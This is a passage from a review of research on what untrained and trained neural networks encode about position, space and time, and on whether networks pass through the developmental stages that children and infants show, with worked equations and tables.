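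The word "learn" in their title turns out to be too strong. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors to a causal transformer with random, frozen weights and no position encoding. A small nonlinear probe could still estimate each token's position, and did so better when the network had more layers. Small random weights make attention almost even, so the output at position m is close to a plain average of m unrelated vectors. Averaging more vectors leaves less variance:

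variance at position m ≈ d²σ⁴ / m

d is the length of the vectors and σ is the standard deviation of the random weights. With the values Chi and colleagues used (d = 768 and σ = 0.02), the variance at position m is about 0.094/m. It falls by 9% between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501, so late positions are hard to tell apart. Without the mask, every position averages the whole sequence, so the variance is the same everywhere.

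Overlap between the averages gives a second cue to position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) traces position to the similarity of nearby embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. In the random network, the averages at positions 10 and 11 share ten vectors. Under the same assumptions, their correlation is √(10/11), or 0.95, while the correlation between positions 10 and 40 is √(10/40), or 0.5. Both calculations assume that the input vectors are unrelated, but real text repeats words. Chi and colleagues therefore checked a fully trained model and found that the variance in its lowest layer still shrank much as predicted, though the pattern weakened in higher layers.

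### A fading trace of time

A recurrent network receives its input one step at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, use a common update equation:

h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α [W φ(h(t)) + B u(t) + b]

In this equation, h is the list of the units' states, u is the input, W holds the connections between units, B holds the connections from the input, b is a constant and φ is a fixed curve. The decay rate α sets how quickly the old state fades.

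Suppose there are no connections between units, b is zero and a brief signal arrives. Each later step multiplies its trace by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, 35% of the trace remains after 10 steps, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50. If the original strength is known, the number of elapsed steps is

k = ln(trace / original) / ln(1 − α)

A weak recent signal and a strong old one can look the same in a single decaying trace. Random connections make it possible to distinguish them by producing many decay rates at once. If φ is linear, each step multiplies the state by the matrix (1 − α)I + αW, and different components of the state generally shrink at different rates. If one component keeps 90% of its size per step and another keeps 50%, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, regardless of the signal's strength. A readout can therefore calculate the elapsed time from this ratio.

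A recurrent network can hold a fading trace of recent input even if its connections are untrained. Reservoir computing uses this property by leaving the connections random and training only the readout. The random weights must be small enough that activity fades rather than grows, and noise eventually obscures the trace. Still, a probe that recovers the time since the last event from a trained recurrent network may be detecting information that was present before training.

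### Place and direction units without a sense of place

Some cells in and around the rat hippocampus fire depending on where the animal is or which way it is facing. Place cells fire at one or a few locations, border cells fire near a wall, and head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a particular direction. Grid cells fire at many locations, which form a triangular lattice across the floor.

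Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, asked whether such units also occur in networks that were not designed for navigation. They built a virtual laboratory and captured views in 24 directions from each of 289 locations on a square grid. They ran these 6,936 views through VGG, ResNet and a vision transformer, using both versions trained to recognise objects and versions with random weights. They then fitted linear probes using the views from 30% of the locations and tested how well the probes predicted location, heading and distance to the nearest wall for the rest.

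The probes did better than chance on every network, including the untrained ones, though the trained VGG outperformed its untrained version. Many units also met standard criteria for place, border or head-direction cells, and most of these responded to both place and direction.

Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how closely they resembled a type of spatial cell, removed the top ones and fitted new probes to the rest. The predictions hardly changed, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the probe harmed the predictions more, but the probes could still recover position from the remaining units.

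The chance level came from guesses that ignore the image, such as always choosing the centre of the room. Nearby viewpoints give similar images, so a probe on the raw pixels might also beat chance. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that the random layers add anything.

Reviewers of the paper also objected that many of the border units prefer one heading, so they may be responding to the view of a wall from a certain angle. They added that cells in the rat keep their tuning in the dark, whereas a purely visual unit would lose it. One reviewer called linear decoding from so many units a weak test, and another noted that no grid cells appeared. Luo and colleagues answer that their networks are a null model, not a theory of the brain. Researchers who claim a special role for a type of cell should first rule out that it would arise in any complex network. The experiment is convincing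 as a null model, but it does not support the word "superfluousness" in the title. Luo and colleagues fitted new probes after each removal, so the test shows that the information is redundant, not that an animal or network that navigates could do without the removed units.

*Emergence of Functional and Structural Properties of the Head Direction System* (Cueva, Wang and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, describes a network that uses its direction units. The researchers trained 100 recurrent units to track heading from turning speed. Some became "compass" units, which respond to heading, and others became "shifters", which respond to both heading and turning. When the researchers cut the connections from the compass units, the network lost its estimate of heading. Cutting the connections from the clockwise shifters made the estimate drift anticlockwise. The researchers did not refit the readout,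 so these errors show that the network relied on these units.

### Motion units and resemblance to the brain

VGG and ResNet receive one image at a time, so they cannot respond to motion. A network that receives two frames usually has some preference for direction even before training. For example, a unit might be connected to two neighbouring pixels in both frames. A dot moving right lights the left pixel in frame one and the right pixel in frame two, while a dot moving left lights the right pixel first and then the left. The unit's response to each movement is the sum of two different random weights, and the two sums are almost never equal. Convolution repeats this preference at every location in the image. A unit that prefers the same direction across different shapes and speeds would be more impressive.

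Speed is even easier for a network that receives it as an input. *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reports many units whose activity rises linearly with running speed, as in some rat cells. But speed is one of the network's two inputs, so random input weights would make units respond to it even before training.

Other researchers compare networks with brains by using linear regression to predict the firing of recorded cells from the activity of a network's units. A high score might seem to show that the two have a similar structure. However, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, point out that these scores tend to rise with the variety of the network's activity, measured as its effective dimensionality:

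D = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Ten equal variances give D = 10, while a single dominant variance gives a D near 1. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of D for networks compared with mouse entorhinal cortex (the area that contains grid cells), macaque visual cortex and human hearing. If an untrained convolutional network predicted visual cortex well, the most likely explanation might therefore be that random filters produce varied activity. Before crediting convolution itself, researchers would need to compare the network with a random network without convolution whose activity was equally varied.

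### Networks trained to track their own position

An animal walking in the dark can estimate its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. A fading trace is not enough for this, because the first movement counts as much as the latest one. Cueva and Wei ran their simulations for 500 steps with the equivalent of α = 0.1. At that rate, the trace of a movement would almost vanish within 50 steps unless the connections between units sustained it.

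In one experiment, a network of 100 recurrent units received the speed and heading of a simulated animal and was trained to output its coordinates, with penalties for large weights and high activity. Some units became active along one wall, like border cells. Others became active at several locations on a regular lattice, which was rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones. The lattices repeated only a few times, fewer than in rats.

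Early in training, all units responded much like border cells, and some later became grid-like. Rats show roughly the same order, with border cells present about two weeks after birth and grid cells mature at about four weeks. Cueva and Wei suggest that border responses may be easier for a network to produce. The order would then come from optimisation, though it is not evidence that the network's answers develop in stages.

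*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how often grids appear by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration, with varying architectures, optimisers and target output formats. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide, but few had even one unit with a high grid score, which measures how closely a unit's activity matches a triangular lattice.

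Whether a network developed grids depended on the format of its training target. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop them, nor did networks trained to output smooth bumps of activity centred on different places. Grids appeared when the target was a particular kind of bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, known as a difference of softmaxes. The width of this bump determined the spacing of the grid. Rats have several sets of grid cells, with spacings that differ by a factor of about 1.4, but nearly all of these networks produced only one set.

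Cueva and Wei had trained on plain coordinates, so the two results appear to conflict. However, Cueva and Wei used a different optimiser and penalised high activity, a penalty that Schaeffer and colleagues don't list among the settings for their sweep. The disagreement supports the broader point that learning to track position doesn't reliably produce grids.

The researchers who proposed the inhibitory-ring targets replied that their mathematical theory already predicted when grids should appear, and that the result holds for a range of bump widths. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, while their own tests from 8 to 20 cm found the grids highly sensitive to width. They also point out that the same targets produce grids in networks that receive no velocity signal. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it shows that the targets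 can produce grids without path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) defends a more qualified link, interpreting grid cells as high-fidelity codes for path integration under biological constraints and treating those constraints as part of the explanation.

Wang and colleagues train a network of 2,048 units to predict the next sensory observation from a noisy, partly masked one and the animal's speed and rotation. The network never receives a location, either as an input or as a training target. Each unit either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to, as most neurons do. After training, 58 units qualified as grid-like and 307 as place-like, with the place-like ones appearing first. In ten repeats from different random starts, the number of place-like units stayed near 299, but the number of grid-like units averaged 30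 with a standard deviation of 19.

When Wang and colleagues let units mix excitation and inhibition, only 3 grid-like units remained among those without direct input. The data and the task had not changed, so the grids depended on the architecture. Their criterion for grid-like units was fairly lenient, with a minimum grid score of 0.3, compared with 0.8 in the earlier sweep. The data also contributed to the grids, because the simulation gave nearby locations similar observations.

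Experiments on newborn rats suggest that part of the grid system develops without navigation. Grid cells with the same spacing repeat their pattern in two directions, so their joint activity forms a surface that wraps around both ways, like a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports this structure in pups ten days after birth, before their eyes and ears open and before they actively explore. As with the chicks, the structure could come from learning from internally generated activity. But training a network to navigate is probably the wrong model for how this structure first forms in rats, even if experience later ties it to real places.

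### From a position code to a concept of space

A position code is a pattern of activity that varies with position reliably enough for a readout to recover the position. Padding and the causal mask produce one without training, and a fading trace does the same for elapsed time. However, each is tied to a reference point in the input. Padding indicates how far something is from the edge of the image, so the code for a tree changes when the camera turns, though the tree has not moved. The causal mask indicates how many tokens came before. If a story describes a funeral before a wedding that happened earlier, their positions in the text give the wrong order of events.

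John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that the hippocampus contains a cognitive map. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* explains that they thought of this map as an innate, Euclidean framework centred on the world, through which the animal moves. *Navigation outside of the box* defines a cognitive map by what an animal can do with it, such as finding its way to a goal by a route it has never taken. Neither a high probe score nor a unit that resembles a place cell shows that a network can do such things.

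Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, came closer with a simulated rat that had only noisy signals of its own movement and of contact with walls. They trained a recurrent network on 300,000 trials, each in a new room of random shape. In rooms it had not encountered before, the network's error was only about 50% larger than that of a statistical method given the room's shape in advance. Its units had stable place fields in each new room, arranged differently from room to room. A network trained in a single room did not have stable fields in new ones, so this flexibility depended on training in varied rooms. However, the task was only to report a location, not to find a shortcut.

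## Do networks pass through the same stages as children?

To compare a network's stages with a child's, researchers need a known sequence of rules that give different answers to the same questions. Psychologists have described two such sequences for motion, and researchers have trained networks on both. One covers how people relate distance, time and speed from age five to adulthood. The other covers how infants judge whether an object will fall or stay in view.

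### The dog and the footbridge

If a psychologist asks which of two toy trains went faster, a child can watch the trains and ignore how far and how long they travelled. In 1981 Friedrich Wilkening designed tasks that prevented this by hiding either the speed, the time or the distance. *A Connectionist Model of the Development of Velocity, Time, and Distance Concepts* (Buckingham and Shultz, 1994) describes the task in which distance is hidden. A dog and several other animals stand at one end of a footbridge. The other animals run when the dog starts barking and stop when it falls silent. The child knows how fast each kind of animal is, hears the barking and judges how far each animal would get.

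Wilkening inferred the rule behind each age group's answers, where d is distance, t is time and v is velocity:

| Quantity to infer | Five-year-olds | Ten-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | v × t | v × t | v × t |
| Time | d − v | d / v | d / v |
| Velocity | d | d − t | d − t |

Suppose one object travels a distance of 8 in a time of 4, and another travels 6 in 2. The first is faster under the rule v = d (8 against 6), the two tie at 4 under v = d − t, and the second is faster under the correct rule, v = d/t (3 against 2). A child who changes rules therefore changes answers predictably. Subtracting a time from a distance makes no physical sense, but the result still rises with distance and falls with time, as speed does.

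Velocity comes last here, whereas Piaget found that children understand speed first. The findings are compatible because children can see one object overtake another, but Wilkening's task requires them to calculate.

The tasks also differed in memory load. In the distance task, participants of all ages followed the animal's imaginary run with their eyes, so they did not have to multiply. In the velocity task, they had to remember the time. In 1982, Wilkening tried to make the memory load more equal. When five-year-olds heard the barking before learning which animal would run, they switched to adding time and velocity. Showing the time visually in the velocity task changed nothing. It is therefore unclear whether the concept of velocity develops last or is only harder to test.

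### A network that adds its own units

David Buckingham and Thomas Shultz, psychologists at McGill University, simulated this development with cascade-correlation, an algorithm that Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published in 1990. Most networks have a fixed number of hidden units, the units between input and output. A cascade-correlation network starts with none and adds them as it learns:

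1. Connect the inputs directly to the output, and train these weights until the error stops falling.
2. Hold these weights still and train a pool of candidate hidden units, which do not yet affect the output, so that their activity follows the remaining error as closely as possible.
3. Install the best candidate, freeze the weights that lead into it and connect it to the output.
4. Train the output's weights again, now including the one from the new unit. If the error stops falling before the task is solved, repeat from step 2.

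Each candidate tries to maximise

S = |Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚ − Ē)|

where Vₚ is the candidate's activity on problem p, Eₚ is the network's error on that problem, and the bars mark averages. A unit that is active exactly where the network goes wrong is the most useful for correcting it. Later units also receive the activity of earlier ones and can build on them.

In the simulation, each quantity had five input units, one for each value from 1 to 5. To ask for the velocity given a distance of 4 and a time of 2, Buckingham and Shultz switched on the fourth distance unit and the second time unit and left the velocity units at zero. Every network learned all 75 problems, 25 for each quantity. The researchers divided the distance answers by five to give all three kinds of answer the same range.

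Every five epochs (passes through the 75 problems), they compared the network's answers with those of several possible rules. They credited the network with a rule if it explained more than half of the variance in the answers and did so better than the others. All 30 networks went through much the same sequence. The table gives the average epoch at which each rule first applied:

| Rule | Time | Velocity | Distance |
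|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 7 (t = d) | 7 (v = d) | none |
| Additive | 61 (t = d − v) | 61 (v = d − t) | 71 (d = t + v) |
| Multiplicative | 151 (t = d/v) | 150 (v = d/t) | 249 (d = vt) |

The networks acquired the additive rules after adding their first hidden unit, division after the second, and multiplication for distance after the third or fourth. Buckingham and Shultz (2000) report the same order in *The developmental course of distance, time, and velocity concepts*.

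Within each concept, the networks acquired rules in the same order as the children, but they mastered the concepts in a different order. The networks mastered distance last, while Wilkening's participants mastered it first. The networks also used two rules, t = d and v = d/t, that no age group used.

To see whether memory could explain the differences, Buckingham and Shultz trained another 30 networks with unreliable times in the velocity problems. The time was off by one in 34% of presentations, by two in 13%, and rarely by more. In these networks, velocity developed last. Eleven never got beyond subtracting time from distance (v = d − t), and many of the others learned to divide but then went back to subtracting. The simulation predicts that ten-year-olds would divide if the task demanded less memory. Wilkening's 1982 result is some evidence against this, because making the velocity task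 easier had not helped. The simulation also predicts that children younger than five judge time by distance alone.

### Where the first rule comes from

A short calculation shows that the rule v = d follows from the training problems and the lack of hidden units. Without hidden units, a network can only add separate contributions from its inputs. If these are f(d), g(t) and h(v), its answers, apart from a constant, are

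velocity = f(d) + g(t)
time = f(d) + h(v)
distance = g(t) + h(v)

A longer time should lower the answer to a velocity problem and raise the answer to a distance problem, but the same g(t) has to serve both. Over the 75 problems, the contributions with the smallest squared error are, again apart from constants,

f(d) = 0.457d
g(t) = 1.5/t + 0.3t
h(v) = 1.5/v + 0.3v

As distance goes from 1 to 5, f(d) rises by 1.83. As time goes from 1 to 5, g(t) falls from 1.8 to 1.35 and then returns to 1.8. The two requirements on time nearly cancel, so the network's velocity answers depend almost entirely on distance. With these contributions, v = d explains 92% of the variance in those answers, consistent with the over 90% that Buckingham and Shultz measured. The calculation also explains why none of their rules fitted the early distance answers, which are lowest for middling times and speeds.

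The match with five-year-olds depends partly on a technical choice. If the researchers had not divided the distance answers by five, g(t) would be 1.5/t + 1.5t, which rises by 4.8, and the networks would have started with v = t. A network that learned only velocity problems would face no conflict and could learn from the start that more time means lower velocity. Buckingham and Shultz suggest that young children are similarly confused by the inconsistent effects of time and speed, and rely on distance because its role is always the same.

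The first hidden unit resolves the conflict crudely. In the network that the researchers show as typical, the unit's weights from time and velocity have one sign, and its weights from distance have the other. The unit therefore responds differently when a problem supplies a distance, which lets the network subtract in some problems and add in others.

The additive rules are also good approximations. Across the 25 velocity problems, d − t explains 76% of the variance in the correct answers, and for distance, t + v explains 90%. This helps to explain why the networks kept adding for so long in distance problems, since multiplying would have reduced the error only slightly. It also means that the labels alone can't prove a sudden change, because a network's label would flip once d/t fitted better than d − t, even if its answers had drifted steadily from one rule to the other. The abrupt changes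 after the network installed a new unit are better evidence for separate stages.

### Fixed networks that are too weak or too powerful

To test whether growth is necessary for this sequence, Buckingham and Shultz (1996), in *Computational Power and Realistic Cognitive Development*, gave the same problems to networks that had all their hidden units from the start. They trained 180 networks of each of four designs, combining three learning rates with three momentum settings. Momentum carries part of each training step over into the next.

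| Hidden units | Additive rules for both time and velocity | Multiplicative rules for both | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 13 | most | 5 |
| Three | 4 | 180 | 3 |
| Two layers of two | 6 | 172 | 1 |

The numbers are counts out of 180. Networks with one hidden unit usually got stuck at v = d and t = d. Those with more units usually went straight from these rules to division. The additive rule for distance was easier to find and appeared in 94 of the networks with two hidden units.

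Cascade-correlation also differs from these networks in that its inputs keep a direct connection to the output. Buckingham and Shultz therefore added such connections to 20 fixed networks with two hidden units. Fourteen went from the identity rules to division, skipping the additive rules, so direct connections alone don't produce the sequence.

The experiment provides good evidence that these fixed networks skip stages, but weaker evidence that all fixed networks must do so. The study counted a stage only if the same rule fit best at four consecutive checks, so a phase of subtraction that lasted only ten epochs did not count. Cascade-correlation's training schedule also favours stages, because it adds a unit only once progress stalls. Buckingham and Shultz acknowledge that they compared only one algorithm of each kind.

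Later research on fixed networks weakens their general conclusion further. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) explains that a network that starts from very small weights can learn increasingly complex functions in phases. Its loss stays level for long periods and then drops sharply. During the level periods, training passes close to saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but lower losses are still reachable. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites findings that groups of units in shallow networks end up with the same activity, apart from its scale. Such a network works much like a smaller one, and can gain power when a group splits up or new units become active. Mathematicians have proved that learning happens in phases for certain simple networks, but not for networks in general. These results also don't show that a fixed network would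 pass through Wilkening's rules. But the 1996 experiment did not test whether one would do so with small enough starting weights, because it varied learning rate and momentum, not the size of the starting weights.

### Does growth explain how new concepts arise?

The argument over growing networks was partly about an older objection to Piaget. In 1980 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it. To learn "red square", a child must already be able to represent red, square and their combination. If he was right, learning could never enable a child to represent anything it could not represent before.

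Mareschal and Shultz (1996) claim in *Generative connectionist networks and constructivist cognitive development* that this argument does not apply to growing networks. Shultz's chapter *Developmental Transitions* illustrates the claim with the concept "red or square, but not both". A standard fixed network with fewer than two hidden units can never represent this concept, but a growing network can add the units it needs. The chapter therefore uses "development" only for changes to a network's structure and calls changes to its weights "learning". It compares adding a hidden unit to Piaget's reflective abstraction, in which a child reorganises existing knowledge at a higher level.

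Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) disagree in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*. They regard a new hidden unit as an added resource of the kind Fodor had in mind when he allowed that maturation can make a system more powerful. *Developmental Transitions* replies to a related suggestion, that recruiting a unit is no different from strengthening a weak one in a fixed network. A weak unit still sends activity and affects how the other weights change, while a unit that hasn't been recruited does neither. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer Raijmakers and Molenaar, because the ability to recruit units was part of the algorithm from the start.

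Another objection, for which Raijmakers and Molenaar cite Marcus's *Can connectionism save constructivism?* (1998), is that networks may learn only associations tied to their training examples. The velocity networks are vulnerable to this criticism. Each value has its own input unit, so if training had left out distance 4, the weights from that unit would never have changed. A child who understood distances 3 and 5 would have no trouble with 4. Buckingham and Shultz trained the networks on all 75 problems and used the same problems to diagnose the networks' rules, so "v = d/t" describes a pattern in their answers to problems they had been trained on.

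*Developmental Transitions* answers the general criticism with a different cascade-correlation network, which learned sentence patterns such as "ga ti ti" and recognised them in new words. It could generalise partly because its inputs described how vowel-like each sound was, so new words used the same input units as old ones. Buckingham and Shultz note that the velocity networks went through the same sequence of rules when their input codes used shared units. The sequence therefore doesn't depend on having a separate unit for each value, though this doesn't show that those networks could handle values they hadn't been trained on.

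Raijmakers and Molenaar also ask whether a change of rule is a genuine jump. They use the balance scale task, in which a child sees weights at various distances from the centre of a beam and predicts which side will tip. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) repeated well-known simulations of this task with a fixed network. They report that they found no sudden transitions using mathematical tests, although similar tests on children had found them. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) had already used cascade-correlation for this task in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, and Buckingham and Shultz say that growing networks reach the task's last stage more successfully than fixed ones.

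Raijmakers and Molenaar propose bifurcation as an alternative to adding units. In a bifurcation, a steady change in one parameter makes a stable state appear or vanish, and behaviour jumps. They show this in a network that sorts patterns into categories. Changing how far the inhibitory connections between its units reach switches the network between having one active category unit and having several, which means a network can change abruptly without gaining units. However, they adjusted the reach themselves, so the example doesn't show that learning would cause the jump.

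### Blocks, screens and infants

Infants learn about falling and hidden objects much earlier than children learn to calculate speed. Renée Baillargeon, a developmental psychologist, mapped their progress with violation-of-expectation tests. She describes four rules for whether one block will support another:

| Age | A block stays up if |
|---|---|
| 3 months | it touches the other block anywhere |
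| 5 months | it rests on top of the other block |
| 6.5 months | enough of it rests on the other block |
| 12.5 months | its weight is supported, taking its shape into account |

The last rule matters for lopsided blocks, such as an L-shaped one, where half the length may hold much more than half the weight.

In Baillargeon's experiments, infants watch an object pass behind a screen with a gap in it. At 2.5 months, they expect the object to stay hidden if the two sides of the screen are connected anywhere. At 3 months, they expect to see it through the gap if the connection is only at the top. By 3.5 months, they also expect to see it above a connection at the bottom if the object is taller than the connection.

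### When more data stands for age

Binz and Endres (2019), in *Emulating Human Developmental Stages with Bayesian Neural Networks*, used the amount of training data to represent age. They trained separate networks on between 256 and 8,192 small, simplified images, each until learning had finished. For each image, the networks received the correct answer about whether the block would be stable or whether the object would be visible.

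A Bayesian network learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Training maximises

Σᵢ E[ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, W)] − KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

The sum is higher when the network gives the correct answers yᵢ for the N images xᵢ. The KL term measures how far the learned weights q(W) have moved from the starting assumption p(W), which gives higher probability to simple networks. Only the sum grows with N. If a refinement adds 100 units to the KL term and improves the fit by 0.1 per image, it improves the objective only with more than 1,000 images. More data therefore allows the network to learn more complex rules.

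In the hidden-object test, the networks learned in the same order as infants. With more than 512 images, they made under 10% errors when the screen had no connection across the gap. They needed thousands of images when the gap was connected at the top, and more still when it was connected at the bottom. The order matched less closely for support problems. The networks learned the two simplest rules before the other two, but the difference between the last two was marginal. Each kind of problem had the same number of training images, so frequency can't explain these results. However, no single network passed through the sequence, because separate networks were trained on each size of data set. The starting assumption was also designed to favour simple solutions.

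### When training time stands for age

Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, tested whether ordinary training reproduces the order in which children learn Baillargeon's support rules. Their network learned to predict 100,000 short videos of two blocks, without labels for which arrangements were stable. After every epoch, they measured its surprise at videos that broke or followed each rule. They then fitted a straight line to the difference over training. The slopes were 0.390 for contact, 0.261 for type of contact, 0.170 for overlap and 0.059 for shape, the same order as in children.

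But a slope depends on both how soon the network learned a rule and how strongly it reacts to a violation. Suppose a network learns the contact and shape rules at the same pace over 100 epochs, and ends with differences in surprise of 39 and 5.9. The slopes would be 0.39 and 0.059, although the network learned neither rule first. The difference may be larger for contact simply because a block hovering in mid-air looks less like the expected video than an L-shaped block that should have tipped.

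A year later, the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, compared two ideas of development. If development is optimisation, one network's checkpoints should follow the children's order. If it is growing complexity, fully trained networks with increasing capacity should do so. Training minimises

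Σₜ ( E[−ln p(oₜ | sₜ)] + β E[KL(q(sₜ | o₁…oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁))] )

Here oₜ is the frame at time t and sₜ is part of the network's internal summary of the scene. The first term is the error in reconstructing the frame. The second measures how much the new frame changes the summary that the network had predicted, and β weights this term. Storing an extra unit of information lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than β units, which is eight units at β = 8 and one at β = 1. Lower values of β therefore let the summary hold more information.

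The researchers tested rules about support, hidden objects and collisions, using 80 pairs of videos for each rule. They counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had a higher reconstruction error than the possible one in most frames.

- **Support:** The network learned three of the four rules, all at about the same rate. Shape, which children learn last, ended with the second-highest score.
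- **Hidden objects:** The network learned all three rules at about the same time.
- **Collisions:** The network never made the children's errors. Infants at first expect a moving object to push a stationary one equally far whatever their sizes. At around eight months they also treat tall, upright objects as immovable. The network was more surprised by both of these false outcomes than by the true ones throughout training.

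Changing β did not produce the children's order in any of the three tests. The collision test is the most informative because it can detect wrong answers that follow a rule, as well as the order in which abilities appear.

This study could still have missed a brief sequence, such as the network learning contact before overlap within the first epoch. The first checkpoint came at the end of that epoch, after 99,000 videos or about 3,100 training steps, and the plotted curves average over ten epochs.

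| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands for age | Amount of data | Training time | Training time, or capacity |
| Input | Still images in 2D | Videos of 3D scenes | Videos of 3D scenes |
| What the network learns to predict | The right answer | The video | The video |
| Measure | Share of wrong answers | Slope of the difference in surprise | Share of pairs judged correctly |
| Same order as children | Hidden objects yes, support partly | Support yes | No |

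Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that the disagreement with Binz and Endres may come from simpler images, simpler networks or a limit on the complexity of the weights instead of the internal summary, but they leave open which one matters. The disagreement with their own 2022 result is harder to explain this way, because both studies used the same type of network. The 2022 paper defined surprise as the KL term, but repeating the 2023 analysis with that definition made little difference. The scoring is probably responsible, since the share of pairs judged correctly doesn't depend on the size of the surprise.

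### Newer comparisons

Recent studies mostly either compare fully trained models with children or follow models through training without matched data from children. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) compares vision models with children aged three to six on seven classes of geometric concepts. Transformers were more accurate than the children overall, and much the same classes were easy or hard for both. The study does not show whether transformers also learn these concepts in the same order as children.

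Studies of language models follow training more closely, but they test other abilities. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Olmo2 mastered grammar long before it could pass false-belief tests, which require tracking what someone wrongly thinks. For physical concepts, *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes the order in which abilities emerge in a model trained on video filmed from a child's viewpoint, and calls for matched tests of children and models.

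Research on early language already has a method for this. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes MetaEval, which pools many infant experiments to estimate how strongly infants show an ability at each age. Researchers then run the corresponding test on a model at simulated ages and compare how the ability changes with age in the model and in infants. Applying MetaEval to support events would mean combining the looking-time studies of each rule and testing closely spaced model checkpoints on the same kinds of scenes.

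Even a close match would not show that networks and children learn in the same way, since both may simply start with what is easy. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes a phase before any of these rules, in which learners rely on how often each answer is right and largely ignore the question. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics, such as averages, before complex ones, but notes that they may instead be learning the most frequent patterns first, if simple patterns are also the most common in the data. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) warns that the order in which a model receives its data can also produce an apparent developmental sequence.

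*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) therefore asks researchers to change the data, the training or the architecture and check whether the sequence changes as a theory predicts. The infants' belief that tall objects can't be moved would be a good first test. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect that infants acquire it by living among walls and furniture, which the team's simulated collisions did not include. If so, a network trained on videos of ordinary rooms should acquire the belief, and an identical network trained on videos of rooms where tall things often slide or topple should not.

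## Can a general video predictor learn how objects move?

To predict what comes next in a video, a network needs a way to track the things in it. Designers can build in a list of separate objects or let the network find whatever units help it predict. Researchers have tested both designs using the violation-of-expectation method.

### A network that receives objects

A DeepMind team took the first approach in 2022 with PLATO (Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects). With every frame, PLATO receives a mask showing which pixels belong to which object, and labels that track each object over time. One part of the network compresses each object into 16 numbers. Another learns to predict each object's next 16 numbers from its past and its interactions with other objects.

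The team trained PLATO on 300,000 short simulated videos of objects that roll, fall, collide and pass behind a curtain. They tested it on videos of other events, in sets of two possible and two impossible videos made from the same frames. For comparison, they trained a "flat" version that compressed the whole scene into 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object lists. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, averaged over five random starts.

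| Concept | PLATO | Flat version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects do not jump from place to place | 89 | 71 |
| Directional inertia: objects do not change direction for no reason | 73 | 69 |
| Solidity: objects do not pass through each other | 72 | 50 |
| Persistence: objects do not vanish | 68 | 51 |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep properties such as shape | 66 | 49 |

The flat version scored 69% on inertia, but its results varied so much between random starts that this score is not reliably above chance. PLATO needed training as well as its object lists, since it showed no surprise effect until its prediction part was trained. Training on about 28 hours of video brought its average to 75%.

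In preliminary experiments, the flat version's disadvantage was considerably smaller when the training videos were much more like the tests. We would expect this if the architecture constrains learning without supplying the content, because the two designs would then differ mainly on unfamiliar cases. But PLATO never had to learn that the world contains objects, and that knowledge is a large part of what Spelke's core system for objects is supposed to provide.

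### Predicting features instead of pixels

V-JEPA, the Meta network whose surprise scores served as an example earlier, receives no masks or labels. In training, a program takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and cuts it into 1,568 blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. It then hides large areas of the picture for the whole clip. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, called features, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden blocks. A second encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the target. Training minimises

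loss = ‖predicted features − target features‖₁

The target encoder doesn't learn by gradient descent. Its weights slowly follow those of the first encoder:

new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × encoder weights

α starts at 0.998, so at first the target weights move 0.2% of the way towards the encoder's at each step. This helps to prevent a trivial solution in which both encoders give every block the same features. The loss would then be zero, but the features would be useless.

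A network that predicts pixels has to account for every detail, including the flicker of each leaf. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out unpredictable details and keep what helps to predict the hidden areas. Garrido and colleagues suspected that it would keep information about the structure and movement of objects.

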